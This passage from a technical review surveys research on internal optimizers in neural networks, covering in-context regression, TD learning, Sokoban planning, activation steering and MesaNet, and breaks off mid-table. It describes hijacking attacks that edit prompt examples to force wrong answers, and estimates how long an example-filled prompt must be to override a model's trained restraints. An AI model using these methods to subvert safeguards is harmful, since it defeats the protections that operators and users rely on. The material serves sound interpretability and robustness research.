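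This finding identifies the heads that matter but doesn't exclude an optimizer, since a vector could store the result of a fit. If the tasks are few and familiar, the vector only has to select one of them. For regression with new random weights, the vector would have to contain the weights, and the model would still need some way to calculate them.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, a less familiar but still simple task in which the examples contain sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and the model has to continue the pattern. Path patching, which replaces the signals between chosen parts of a network with those from another prompt and measures the effect on the answer, revealed the same three groups of heads in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama-3, these were five previous-token heads in layers 21 to 24, three function-induction heads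 in layers 23 to 26, and seven consolidation heads in layers 28 to 31. The arrangement resembles an induction head that carries over the operation "add one" instead of a token.

One can also describe this as a gradient step. Let $f(x)$ be the correct sum, and let the internal model predict $f(x) + b$, where $b$ is a single adjustable number. One step of size 1 on the squared error, starting from $b = 0$, sets $b$ to the average of $y_i - f(x_i)$, which is 1. Examples with mixed offsets could distinguish the two descriptions. If half the sums are one too high and the other half are three too high, the gradient step gives an offset of 2, while copying a single example's offset gives 1 or 3.

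Other results are similarly ambiguous. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment in which rare examples influenced language models more than common ones, as they do in people. The experimenters took this as a sign of error-driven learning like gradient descent, in which larger errors cause larger updates. But a Bayesian predictor also updates more on unexpected examples than on expected ones.

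### Numbers in the prompt

Numerical prompts are closer to the regression studies, and language models handle them well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), LLaMA received the first 29 numbers of a sequence and predicted the thirtieth. Its predictions explained 99.58 percent of the variance in the correct answers, so its typical error was about 6.5 percent of their standard deviation. The model can therefore use the pattern, but simpler rules may also do well. On a smooth curve, for example, adding the difference between the last two numbers to the last number often gives a good guess.

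*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an unfinished and undated personal write-up, compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about two dozen regression methods. Each of 100 prompts contained 25 examples of a nonlinear function of four inputs. The write-up reports that the model's squared error was 20 to 30 percent lower than that of the best standard method on about half of the prompts. On the rest, the model performed much like nearest-neighbour methods. Its preference between candidate answers changed sharply around layers 27 to 31.

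The write-up treats good performance on nonlinear regression as a strong hint of internal optimization, because such problems usually have no closed-form solution. But nearest-neighbour methods predict nonlinear functions without minimizing anything, and here they were among the closest matches. The sharp change in late layers doesn't identify an algorithm either, because it may only be where the model turns an already calculated answer into a number token.

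### A quantity to predict, find and alter

The evidence would be stronger if researchers found an intermediate quantity in a language model that a particular algorithm would compute, and if altering it had the predicted effect. Experiments on reward learning have come closest, because researchers located temporal-difference signals in a language model and changed them. A test for regression could start with a prompt that gives a function's values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and has the model predict the value at 5. Llama 3.1 8B suits such tests because it represents every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token.

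Changing one label at a time would show how much each example influences the answer. The table gives the change in the answer when one label rises by 1. Least squares and gradient descent both fit a line with a slope and an intercept, and gradient descent starts from zero.

| Method | Label at 1 | Label at 2 | Label at 3 | Label at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One gradient step of size 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
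| Copying the nearest label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the last difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Raising the first label tilts the least-squares line downwards, which lowers the answer at 5. An average of the labels would rise instead, because all its weights are positive. Measuring how each label affects the answer would help rule out several explanations before anyone looked inside the model.

The intermediate quantity would be each example's residual, which theory predicts at every layer if each layer takes a gradient step. A probe should be able to read these residuals, and do much worse on an untrained network. Researchers could then add a fixed amount to the first example's residual at a chosen layer. For the remaining layers, this would be equivalent to changing that example's label, so the answer should change as it would under the remaining steps of gradient descent.

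With a step size of 0.2, raising the first label increases the answer if ten or fewer steps remain, and lowers it if eleven or more remain. Researchers who raise the label in an early layer should therefore see the answer fall, and those who raise it in a late layer should see it rise. A different step size would move the point of reversal, so they would first have to estimate the step size from the residuals. With GD++, raising the label could still lower the answer in late layers, because by then a single step comes close to the least-squares answer.

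## In-context reinforcement learning: internal optimizers with a reward

Internal optimizers can also work with rewards instead of prediction errors. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does. Some agents keep learning from rewards after training ends, with their weights fixed, by using the record of states, actions and rewards in their input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

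### Values and temporal-difference errors

At every step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy. Later rewards count less in this total because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between zero and one.

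On average, the value of a state therefore equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far the current estimates $v$ are from this:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s) .$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s$ the current state and $s'$ the next one. TD learning adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $v(s)$.

Suppose state A gives no reward and leads to B, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value of B is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 2$, and the value of A is half of that. The table starts at zero, and each update adds the full TD error.

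| Updates | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | TD error at A | TD error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The larger gap between an estimate and its true value starts at 2, for B, and halves with every update.

TD learning resembles regression with $r + \gamma v(s')$ as the label. But the label depends on the estimates, and TD learning treats it as fixed at each step, so it isn't plain gradient descent on any function. Raising the estimate for B by 1 raises the update for A by 0.5, while raising the estimate for A doesn't change the update for B. If the updates followed the gradient of a function, these two effects would be equal.

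### TD learning in a forward pass

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed how linear attention can carry out this update. A vector $x$ of features describes each state, and the estimated value is $w \cdot x$. Each token holds the features $x_j$ of one state, the discounted features $\gamma x_j'$ of the state that followed, and the reward $r_j$. One layer changes only the reward slot:

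$$r_j \leftarrow r_j - w_1 \cdot (x_j - \gamma x_j'), \qquad w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i x_i .$$

The slot then contains the TD error under the new weights $w_1$, and the next layer uses these errors for the next update. The construction is almost the same as that of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the label slots turn into residuals, except that the layer compares each example with $x_j - \gamma x_j'$ instead of $x_j$. The query token has no reward or next state, so its slot ends up holding the negative of the estimated value.

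To see whether training produces these weights, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer with shared weights on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. They left every weight free, and the trained weights closely matched the construction. The same architecture can also run the residual gradient method, which is true gradient descent on the squared TD error, but training consistently led to TD learning instead. TD learning did not appear when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task.

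Their theorem about training is weaker than the experimental result. It covers one layer and shows only that once the weights are in a certain set, the expected training updates keep them there. We also can't learn much about TD learning from one layer. A single TD step from $w = 0$ is the same as a gradient step towards predicting the immediate reward, because every TD error equals the reward when $w = 0$.

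Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study deep looped networks. They assume that the prompt lists every state once, together with the exact average of what follows it. Each layer then multiplies the bound on the error by $\gamma$, as in the example with A and B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, up to 73 percent of the original error can remain after three layers, and at most about 4 percent after 30. They also prove that the expected training update at the TD weights goes to zero as depth grows. This makes those weights a stationary point of training, but they don't prove that training reaches it.

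They then trained 30-layer networks with two base optimizers, one using TD errors and the other using Monte Carlo returns, the discounted rewards an agent actually collects after leaving a state. Over 20 runs each, both produced the same TD weights, so the internal algorithm was not a copy of the training rule.

An internal algorithm that differs from the training rule can also converge to a different answer. Suppose states A and B have the same features, so they must share one value estimate. On a prompt with one transition from each, TD learning settles at 1, where the two TD errors are $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and cancel. The shared estimate closest to the true values of 1 and 2 is 1.5, and Monte Carlo training would favour that answer if queries about A and B were equally common. In the experiments every state had its own feature, so the two answers were the same.

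Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the construction to softmax attention. Each token stores a value estimate for its own state, and attention spreads every TD error over similar states. Their convergence proof requires attention to concentrate on transitions that start from the same state. If a share $m$ of the attention does so, each layer multiplies the bound on the error by

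$$2(1 - m) + \gamma ,$$

apart from sampling error. This is below one only if $m$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/2$, or 95 percent for $\gamma = 0.9$. In trained three-layer networks, the TD pattern in the value weights began to appear only after attention had become fairly concentrated.

All these networks estimate how much reward a given policy will bring. They don't choose actions.

### Learning to choose better actions

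In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to do reinforcement learning in context. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its learning histories, from the first poor attempts to the later good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything before it, across many episodes. Since the recorded policy keeps improving, an accurate prediction of the next action tends to be better than the actions already in the context. On a new task, the transformer acts, adds the outcome to its context and predicts again, so its policy improves while its weights stay fixed. It needed less data than the algorithm that produced the histories.

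Wang and colleagues describe one of these experiments, in which the best choices in the test tasks were the opposite of those in training, so the transformer can't have memorized them. However, the method takes a lot of compute. According to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), a learning history can contain millions of steps, and the compute needed for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

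The improvement doesn't show that the transformer maximizes reward internally, because the transformer may only be continuing the trend in the history. Histories from an algorithm that always settles on the second-best action would help distinguish these possibilities, because a transformer that continues the trend should settle on that action too.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves more about a much simpler network. A single linear attention layer receives a record of recent steps and the weights $w$ of the current value estimate, and outputs improved weights. It performs the update used in SARSA, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. An ordinary program then usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, collects more steps and runs the layer again. Liang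 and Lai give explicit transformer weights that implement this update and actor-critic learning, which adjusts a separate policy alongside the value estimate.

They also prove that training converges to these weights exponentially fast, under several assumptions:

- Attention is linear.
- Training starts close to the right weights, and two blocks of weights that could interfere start at zero.
- The base optimizer follows gradient flow, without random batches.
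- Features and rewards are bounded, and the training tasks vary enough to reveal an error in any relevant weight.
- The effects of errors in the two weight products don't cancel each other out.

The training loss is the squared difference between the layer's output and the SARSA update. The theorem therefore shows that the layer can learn this algorithm when given its updates as targets, but not whether training on rewards alone would produce it.

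In experiments, training did not need to start close to the solution. The relevant weights started from small random values and matched the construction almost perfectly after training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, the average return (the discounted total reward) was 0.41, compared with 0.42 for SARSA. The same layer worked on a small grid with a cliff in the middle, which was unlike anything in its training. It reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA. The best possible average is 4.50 steps, and random moves take about 53.

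Linear attention mattered, since softmax layers trained in the same way reached a return of only 0.11 with one head and 0.14 with two. The actor-critic version also depends on a prompt that already contains part of the policy gradient. When Liang and Lai supplied only the features of the chosen action, the return levelled off at about 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the teacher.

### TD signals in a language model

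Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, which nobody had designed to run TD learning. For each task, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features, called latents. They then checked which latents rose and fell with the TD errors of a conventional algorithm.

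In the first task, Llama was prompted to maximize reward. It chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. Over 30 episodes, Llama often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning, a TD method that assumes the agent will take the best next action, described Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards.

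The best-matching latent, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so it accounted for about a third of the variance. Setting this latent to zero made Llama's choices significantly worse and less like Q-learning. Removing the latent with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make them less like Q-learning. When Demircan and colleagues fixed the TD latent at a strongly negative value, later blocks also followed values and TD errors less closely.

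In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid, and it did better with the true rewards than with random ones. Switching off four latents whose correlations with the TD error were at least 0.75 made its predictions clearly worse. Switching off weakly correlated latents had almost no effect.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 nodes in three clusters and predicted the next node. TD learning can also estimate how often a walk will visit each node in the future, and the best latent had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors in these estimates, compared with only 0.18 for simple surprise at the next node. Removing the TD latent in block 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. TD signals reappeared soon after block 64, which suggests that Llama computes them in more than one place.

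These interventions are stronger evidence than any correlation, but they mainly show that the latents affect Llama's behavior, not that Llama uses a TD rule. If it does, raising the signal after an action should make Llama choose that action more often in the same state, and lowering the signal should make it choose the action less often. Demircan and colleagues measured overall performance and later correlations rather than these changes in choice. They also chose the best match from many latents, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. They acknowledge that they don't know which circuits compute the signals.

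### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, and they concluded that it plans internally.

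Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and examined its activations. The network is recurrent, not a transformer, and its three layers run three times per move. They pass their state on to the next move, so the network can keep working on a plan throughout a level. In training, it earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

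A linear probe could read from the activations which way a box would next move from each square, up to 50 steps ahead and with over 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe gave a different direction, the box moved in that direction in 49 percent of cases. They also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figure to 82.5 percent. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. A similar probe for the player's moves was fairly accurate, but changing the activations it reads altered the player's behaviour only 7 percent of the time.

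Giving the network six extra computing steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and its plan became longer and more accurate during those steps. The network also gains time in ordinary play by moving in circles before it makes irreversible pushes. Its plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times.

But a network can have a plan without searching for it. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of extra time didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

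Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some channels of the network's state store the direction a box will move from each square. Learned filters extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and obstacles receive negative values. The filters encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. This is more like building a route from both ends than comparing finished plans, so whether the network counts as an optimizer again depends on how strictly one defines search.

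Such plans may not require recurrence. The 2024 study also found a plan representation that influences behaviour in a ResNet, which has no recurrence.

### Where the goal comes from

In the TD networks, the SARSA layer and the first two Llama tasks, the rewards are part of the input. Changing them would change the value estimates, so these experiments don't show a goal that training has fixed in the weights. The inner objective can still differ from the training loss, as when TD learning settles on a shared estimate of 1 instead of 1.5, but this makes the estimate wrong rather than giving the network a different goal. Algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate another algorithm, so the network could also inherit that algorithm's mistakes.

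The Sokoban network receives only an image of the level, so any goal it plans towards must be in its weights. This makes it the clearest case here of an objective that could differ from the training reward. On ordinary levels, bringing boxes to targets is the same as bringing them to pink squares, because every target is pink. The two goals differ only on unusual levels, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' example.

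The experiments haven't found such a difference. Even moving in circles is consistent with the training reward, since a six-step detour loses 0.6 points and finishing a level earns 10. AISI asks whether a measurable statistic could reveal an internal objective that diverges from the training objective and that a model conceals. Networks like this one could help test the simpler half of that question, which is whether a statistic can reveal a divergent objective that isn't concealed. Researchers could train some of them on levels that leave the goal ambiguous and check whether the statistic identifies those that learned the wrong goal.

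## How far internal optimizers can be steered

An internal optimizer's answer depends on the examples in the prompt and on the network's weights and activations. Researchers can change any of these, and they can also build layers with an objective they specify. So far, such changes have altered an optimizer's answer more reliably than its objective.

### Altered examples

The inner loss is a sum over the examples in the prompt, so anyone who can edit the examples can move its minimum. For a layer that takes one gradient step from zero, the effect of an edit is easy to calculate. The label of example $j$ enters the prediction with the weight $\frac{\eta}{n}\,(x_j \cdot x_{\text{query}})$, so shifting the prediction by $\delta$ through this label alone requires changing it by

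$$\Delta = \frac{n\,\delta}{\eta\; x_j \cdot x_{\text{query}}} .$$

In the earlier example with labels 2 and 1, the query $(1, 1)$ and $\eta = 2$, the layer correctly outputs 3. Raising the first label by 7 changes the output to 10.

Larger prompts offer limited protection. For the best single layer with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, $\eta/n$ is $1/61$, and the inner product of two random inputs typically has a magnitude of about 4.5, so the label has to change by about 14 times the desired shift in the prediction. Editing the input requires a less extreme change. The smallest such edit adds a multiple of the query to $x_j$, and shifting the prediction by the size of a typical answer requires an input about three times as long as usual.

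Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that replacing one in-context example can force a single linear attention layer to give any answer. They call this a hijacking attack because the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, not just a worse one. The attacker can draw the new input from the usual distribution and choose only its label, or fix any nonzero label and choose only the input. The result holds at every point in training, so training longer doesn't prevent the attack.

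The weakness comes from the algorithm, not from attention. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent on squared error all give predictions that are linear in the labels, so an attacker can shift a prediction as far as they like by making one label extreme enough. A solver that minimized absolute error would resist many of these edits, just as its prediction stayed at 0 when the labels changed from 0, 0 and 9 to 0, 0 and 90.

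For larger networks, Anwar and colleagues searched for attacks numerically. They used 8-layer softmax transformers in the setup of Garg and colleagues and adjusted a few examples by gradient descent until the network gave the answer for a weight vector perpendicular to the original. Changing one input was enough to get very close to the target, while attacks on labels usually needed several examples. Adding layers didn't consistently make the networks more robust. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion, as one would expect from a sum divided by $n$.

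Training on attacked prompts made the networks much harder to hijack. Adding 100,000 steps of such training to a finished network worked about as well as using attacked prompts from the start, and training against attacks that altered three examples also gave considerable protection against attacks that altered seven. Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly with training against input attacks and moderately with training against label attacks. This training may have produced a different kind of algorithm, since no solver that is linear in the labels can withstand an arbitrary change to a label it uses. But the test attacks came from a numerical search, and a better search might find attacks that still work.

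### Attacks as a test of the algorithm

If two networks run the same algorithm with the same settings, a prompt that causes an error in one should cause the same error in the other. Anwar and colleagues compared networks by testing whether such attacks transferred between them. Attacks transferred well between 3-layer transformers trained from different seeds, and between 6-layer ones, but transfer got worse as the networks got larger. The larger networks were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts, so they may have learned different algorithms for the same task. The same may be true of Hagiwara's ten small networks, which reached similar answers by what seemed to be different calculations.

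Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and classical solvers. Prompts designed to hijack one gradient step made the softmax transformers less accurate, but didn't produce the target answer. Attacks on least squares led some, but not all, of the transformers to similar predictions. Attacks on transformers produced answers very different from those of least squares, so the transformers seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

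These results rule out a single gradient step and exact least squares as descriptions of how the transformers behave on attacked prompts. A single gradient step was already a weak candidate for a deep network, since its error on ordinary prompts is hundreds of times too large. The comparison didn't include multi-step solvers such as GD++ or Newton–Schulz, which are more plausible.

Transfer between seeds can also be poor when the networks use the same algorithm. An input vector three times as long as usual roughly doubles the largest curvature of a 40-example prompt, which takes a solver outside the range its stored step sizes suit. Two solvers of the same kind can agree inside that range and differ enormously outside it, as did the two five-layer networks that solved every training prompt exactly. The differences grow with the degree of the polynomial, and hence with depth, which could explain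 why transfer was worst between the largest networks. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell different algorithms from different parameter settings of the same one.

### Trained tokens in the prompt

Training a few input vectors can improve a network's answers without changing its weights. This is called prompt tuning, or prefix tuning when the vectors come before everything else. Von Oswald and colleagues used both to adapt their sequence predictors to regression prompts. The trained separator reduced the harm from false pairs, and adding a trained prefix helped further with the first few examples.

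If the later layers come close to solving least squares, the separator must do more than break up the false pairs. With a separator $e$, the copying layer binds $(x_i, y_i)$, $(y_i, e)$ and $(e, x_{i+1})$. If $e$ is zero, the third pair has no effect, but the second still gives the solver zero as the target for every label, so with many examples $\Phi$ still approaches $W/2$. The separator does remove the random target $x_{i+1}$, which caused the early rise in error. To remove the halving too, the trained token would have to weaken the copying or affect the later layers in some other way, which softmax attention and layer normalization make possible.

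Von Oswald and colleagues also put two regression tasks one after the other in the same prompt, and the transformer learned the second after the first. A loss that weights all examples equally slows the switch to the second task. After equally many examples of each, least squares on the true pairs would return roughly the average of the two tasks' matrices. An optimizer that gradually discounts old examples would adapt faster, but a few tokens in the prompt may not be enough to turn one kind of optimizer into the other.

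### Edited step sizes and preconditioners

In linear transformers, a researcher can change the solver directly because its settings are stored in the weights. For example, multiplying the value–output product by a constant multiplies the step size by the same constant.

A preconditioner can be repaired in the same way. In the earlier example, where the variances changed from $(9, 1)$ to $(1, 9)$, swapping the layer's two stored entries would return the error to its original level without training. But whoever makes this edit has to know the new variances, and a layer that could measure them itself wouldn't need the edit.

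Deeper networks can be steered in a similar way by changing the 16 numbers per head in the compressed formula of von Oswald and colleagues, or the three per layer in EAGLE. These changes mainly affect how quickly the solver moves in each direction and where it stops. They can act like a stronger or weaker ridge penalty, but they don't replace squared error with another loss.

Training a network to imitate a chosen solver gives only partial control over the optimizer it learns. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, a softmax layer trained to imitate plain gradient descent learned normalized steps instead. The paper also proves that the training loss has a unique minimizer and that training converges to it quickly, so repeating the training wouldn't bring the layer any closer to plain gradient descent.

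### Steering activations and adding examples

In pretrained language models, nobody has found step sizes to edit, but researchers can push the activations in a chosen direction. Activation steering usually starts from two contrasting sets of prompts. Subtracting the second set's average activations at some layer from the first set's gives a steering vector $d$. Adding a positive multiple $m\,d$ to the activations during a forward pass makes the behaviour associated with the first set more likely.

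In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) compared activation steering with adding examples to the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as the persona would. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona.

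Their model of the results treats the persona as a hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus the evidence. If steering shifts the prior and $N$ examples supply the evidence, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona are

$$b + a\,m + c\,N^{1-\alpha} ,$$

where $b$ is the unsteered prior and $a$, $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A positive $\alpha$ means that later examples count for less. Because the effects add up in log-odds, steering that hardly changes the model's behaviour without examples can matter a great deal near the point where the answer tips over. The table uses illustrative values, $b = -6$, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and steering that adds 2.

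| Examples | Probability without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

Here steering cuts the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 36 to 16. In general that number is

$$N^* = \left( -\frac{a\,m + b}{c} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each persona, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and measured tipping points had a correlation of 0.97. This is useful for safety because long prompts full of examples can override a model's trained restraints, and the formula estimates how long such a prompt must be.

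Strong steering breaks the formula's linear relation, and the vectors usually work in only one or a few layers. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and the tests covered only choices between a concept and its absence.

The good fit also doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference. A textbook Bayesian would add up evidence from independent examples in proportion to $N$, and the formula includes the exponent $\alpha$ because language models don't. An optimizer could produce the same sum if steering moved its starting point and each example moved it a little further. Adding many examples for and against the persona, in equal numbers, could distinguish the two explanations. In the formula, the examples' contributions cancel and the effect of steering remains, while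 an optimizer that converges would gradually lose its dependence on the starting point, and with it the effect of steering.

### Retargeting a search

A more ambitious idea is to leave the optimizer as it is and give it a new goal. The researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a forum post that calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

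1. Find the network's internal concept for the intended goal, such as what the user wants.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

If this plan worked, it would remove the problem of inner alignment, because developers would set the inner objective themselves, though they would still have to choose a good one. The plan assumes that networks form concepts close to the ones people use, and that they contain a search process that accepts different goals. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption. A network may have only a fuzzy concept of what people care about, since training may not have required a more precise one.

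Commenters on Wentworth's post mostly disputed the second assumption. One cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging who is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could change its goal, but the heuristics would be of little use and the tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. Another commenter argued that a network may do most of its work generating plans and compare only a few of them, so changing how it compares them would achieve little.

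Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful guide to any destination. A general search also has to solve many subproblems, so it must already accept new goals, and steering it would only require replacing the outermost one.

Regression solvers have a simple version of the Stockfish problem, in which changing the objective can break the optimizer even when the minimum stays the same. Their step sizes and preconditioners are heuristics that training has tuned to one loss. Suppose a solver uses a step of $2/11$, the best fixed size for curvatures from 1 to 10, and a researcher retargets it to a loss that counts every error three times as heavily. The curvatures now reach 30, and the solver diverges in any direction where the curvature exceeds 11.

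### A maze agent with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a real agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent was a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, not a transformer. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese in random mazes, always with the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

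The choice was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes parted, a simple model using three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path.

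About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 percent of mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations in this layer often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

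The edits gave only partial control. In small mazes, the average probability per step of heading straight for the chosen square was 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all eleven. If the probability were 0.695 at every step, the agent would have less than a 3 percent chance of completing a ten-step path without a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to reach.

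These edits changed where the network located the cheese but did not give the agent a new kind of goal. Its competing tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner stayed the same. Similarly, the Sokoban interventions changed the direction a box would move but not the aim of getting boxes onto targets. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would mean making the maze agent seek something it had never sought, with the same skill.

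### A layer that solves least squares

Designers can avoid searching for an objective by building one in. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves a ridge regression problem exactly. At position $t$ it finds the matrix that best maps the keys so far to their values,

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \| v_i - \Phi k_i \|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda} \|\Phi\|^2 ,$$

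and outputs $\hat\Phi_t q_t$. The solution is

$$\hat\Phi_t = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\mathsf T} \Big) R_t , \qquad R_t = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^{\mathsf T} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \Big)^{-1} .$$

Inverting a matrix at every position would be expensive. But each new key changes the sum inside the inverse by a matrix of rank one, and a classical identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives the new inverse from the old one:

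$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1} k_t k_t^{\mathsf T} R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^{\mathsf T} R_{t-1} k_t} , \qquad R_0 = \lambda I .$$

This is recursive least squares. For three examples with key 1, values 0, 0 and 9, and $\lambda = 1$, $R_t$ goes from 1 to $1/2$, then $1/3$, then $1/4$. The sum of values times keys is 9, so the layer outputs $9/4 = 2.25$, which is the ridge solution. With a very strong penalty, $R_t$ stays close to $\lambda I$, and the layer behaves like ordinary linear attention.

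On the simulated dynamical systems, a two-layer network, with one softmax layer for copying followed by one mesa-layer, did better than a seven-layer softmax transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues see this as support for their account of what ordinary transformers learn, since adding layers brought those transformers closer to the two-layer network. But this evidence is indirect, because least squares is close to the best method for these tasks, so any network that improved with depth would approach it.

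### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was hard to use in language models. Its recursion has to process tokens one at a time, so training can't make good use of parallel hardware. The recursion also becomes unstable if the layer forgets old tokens, because it discounts the regularization penalty along with the data. If each step keeps 99 percent of the weight on earlier tokens, the penalty is about 23,000 times weaker after 1,000 steps.

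Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems by giving up the recursion for the inverse. Their layer keeps two running sums,

$$G_t = \gamma_t G_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\mathsf T} , \qquad H_t = \gamma_t H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf T} ,$$

where $\gamma_t$ controls forgetting and $\beta_t$ the weight of the new token. The output is

$$G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t ,$$

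with a fixed diagonal penalty $\Lambda$. The layer finds $(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$ by conjugate gradient, starting afresh for every query. Each iteration needs only a product that has the form of linear attention, so existing software can process many tokens in parallel. With no iterations at all, the layer is ordinary gated linear attention.

In most layers of a trained MesaNet, one or two heads had condition numbers that grew with the length of the text, while those of the other heads stayed low. Running a fixed 30 iterations on every head therefore wastes computation. Stopping once the remaining error was small enough gave the same quality with about nine iterations on average.

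The study compared billion-parameter language models that were trained on the same 50 billion tokens and differed only in how they combine information across tokens. Gated DeltaNet, one of the strongest competitors, takes a single gradient step on the newest key–value pair, whereas MesaNet solves for all pairs. Both models use a fixed amount of memory, while a transformer's memory grows with the length of the text.

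| Test | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
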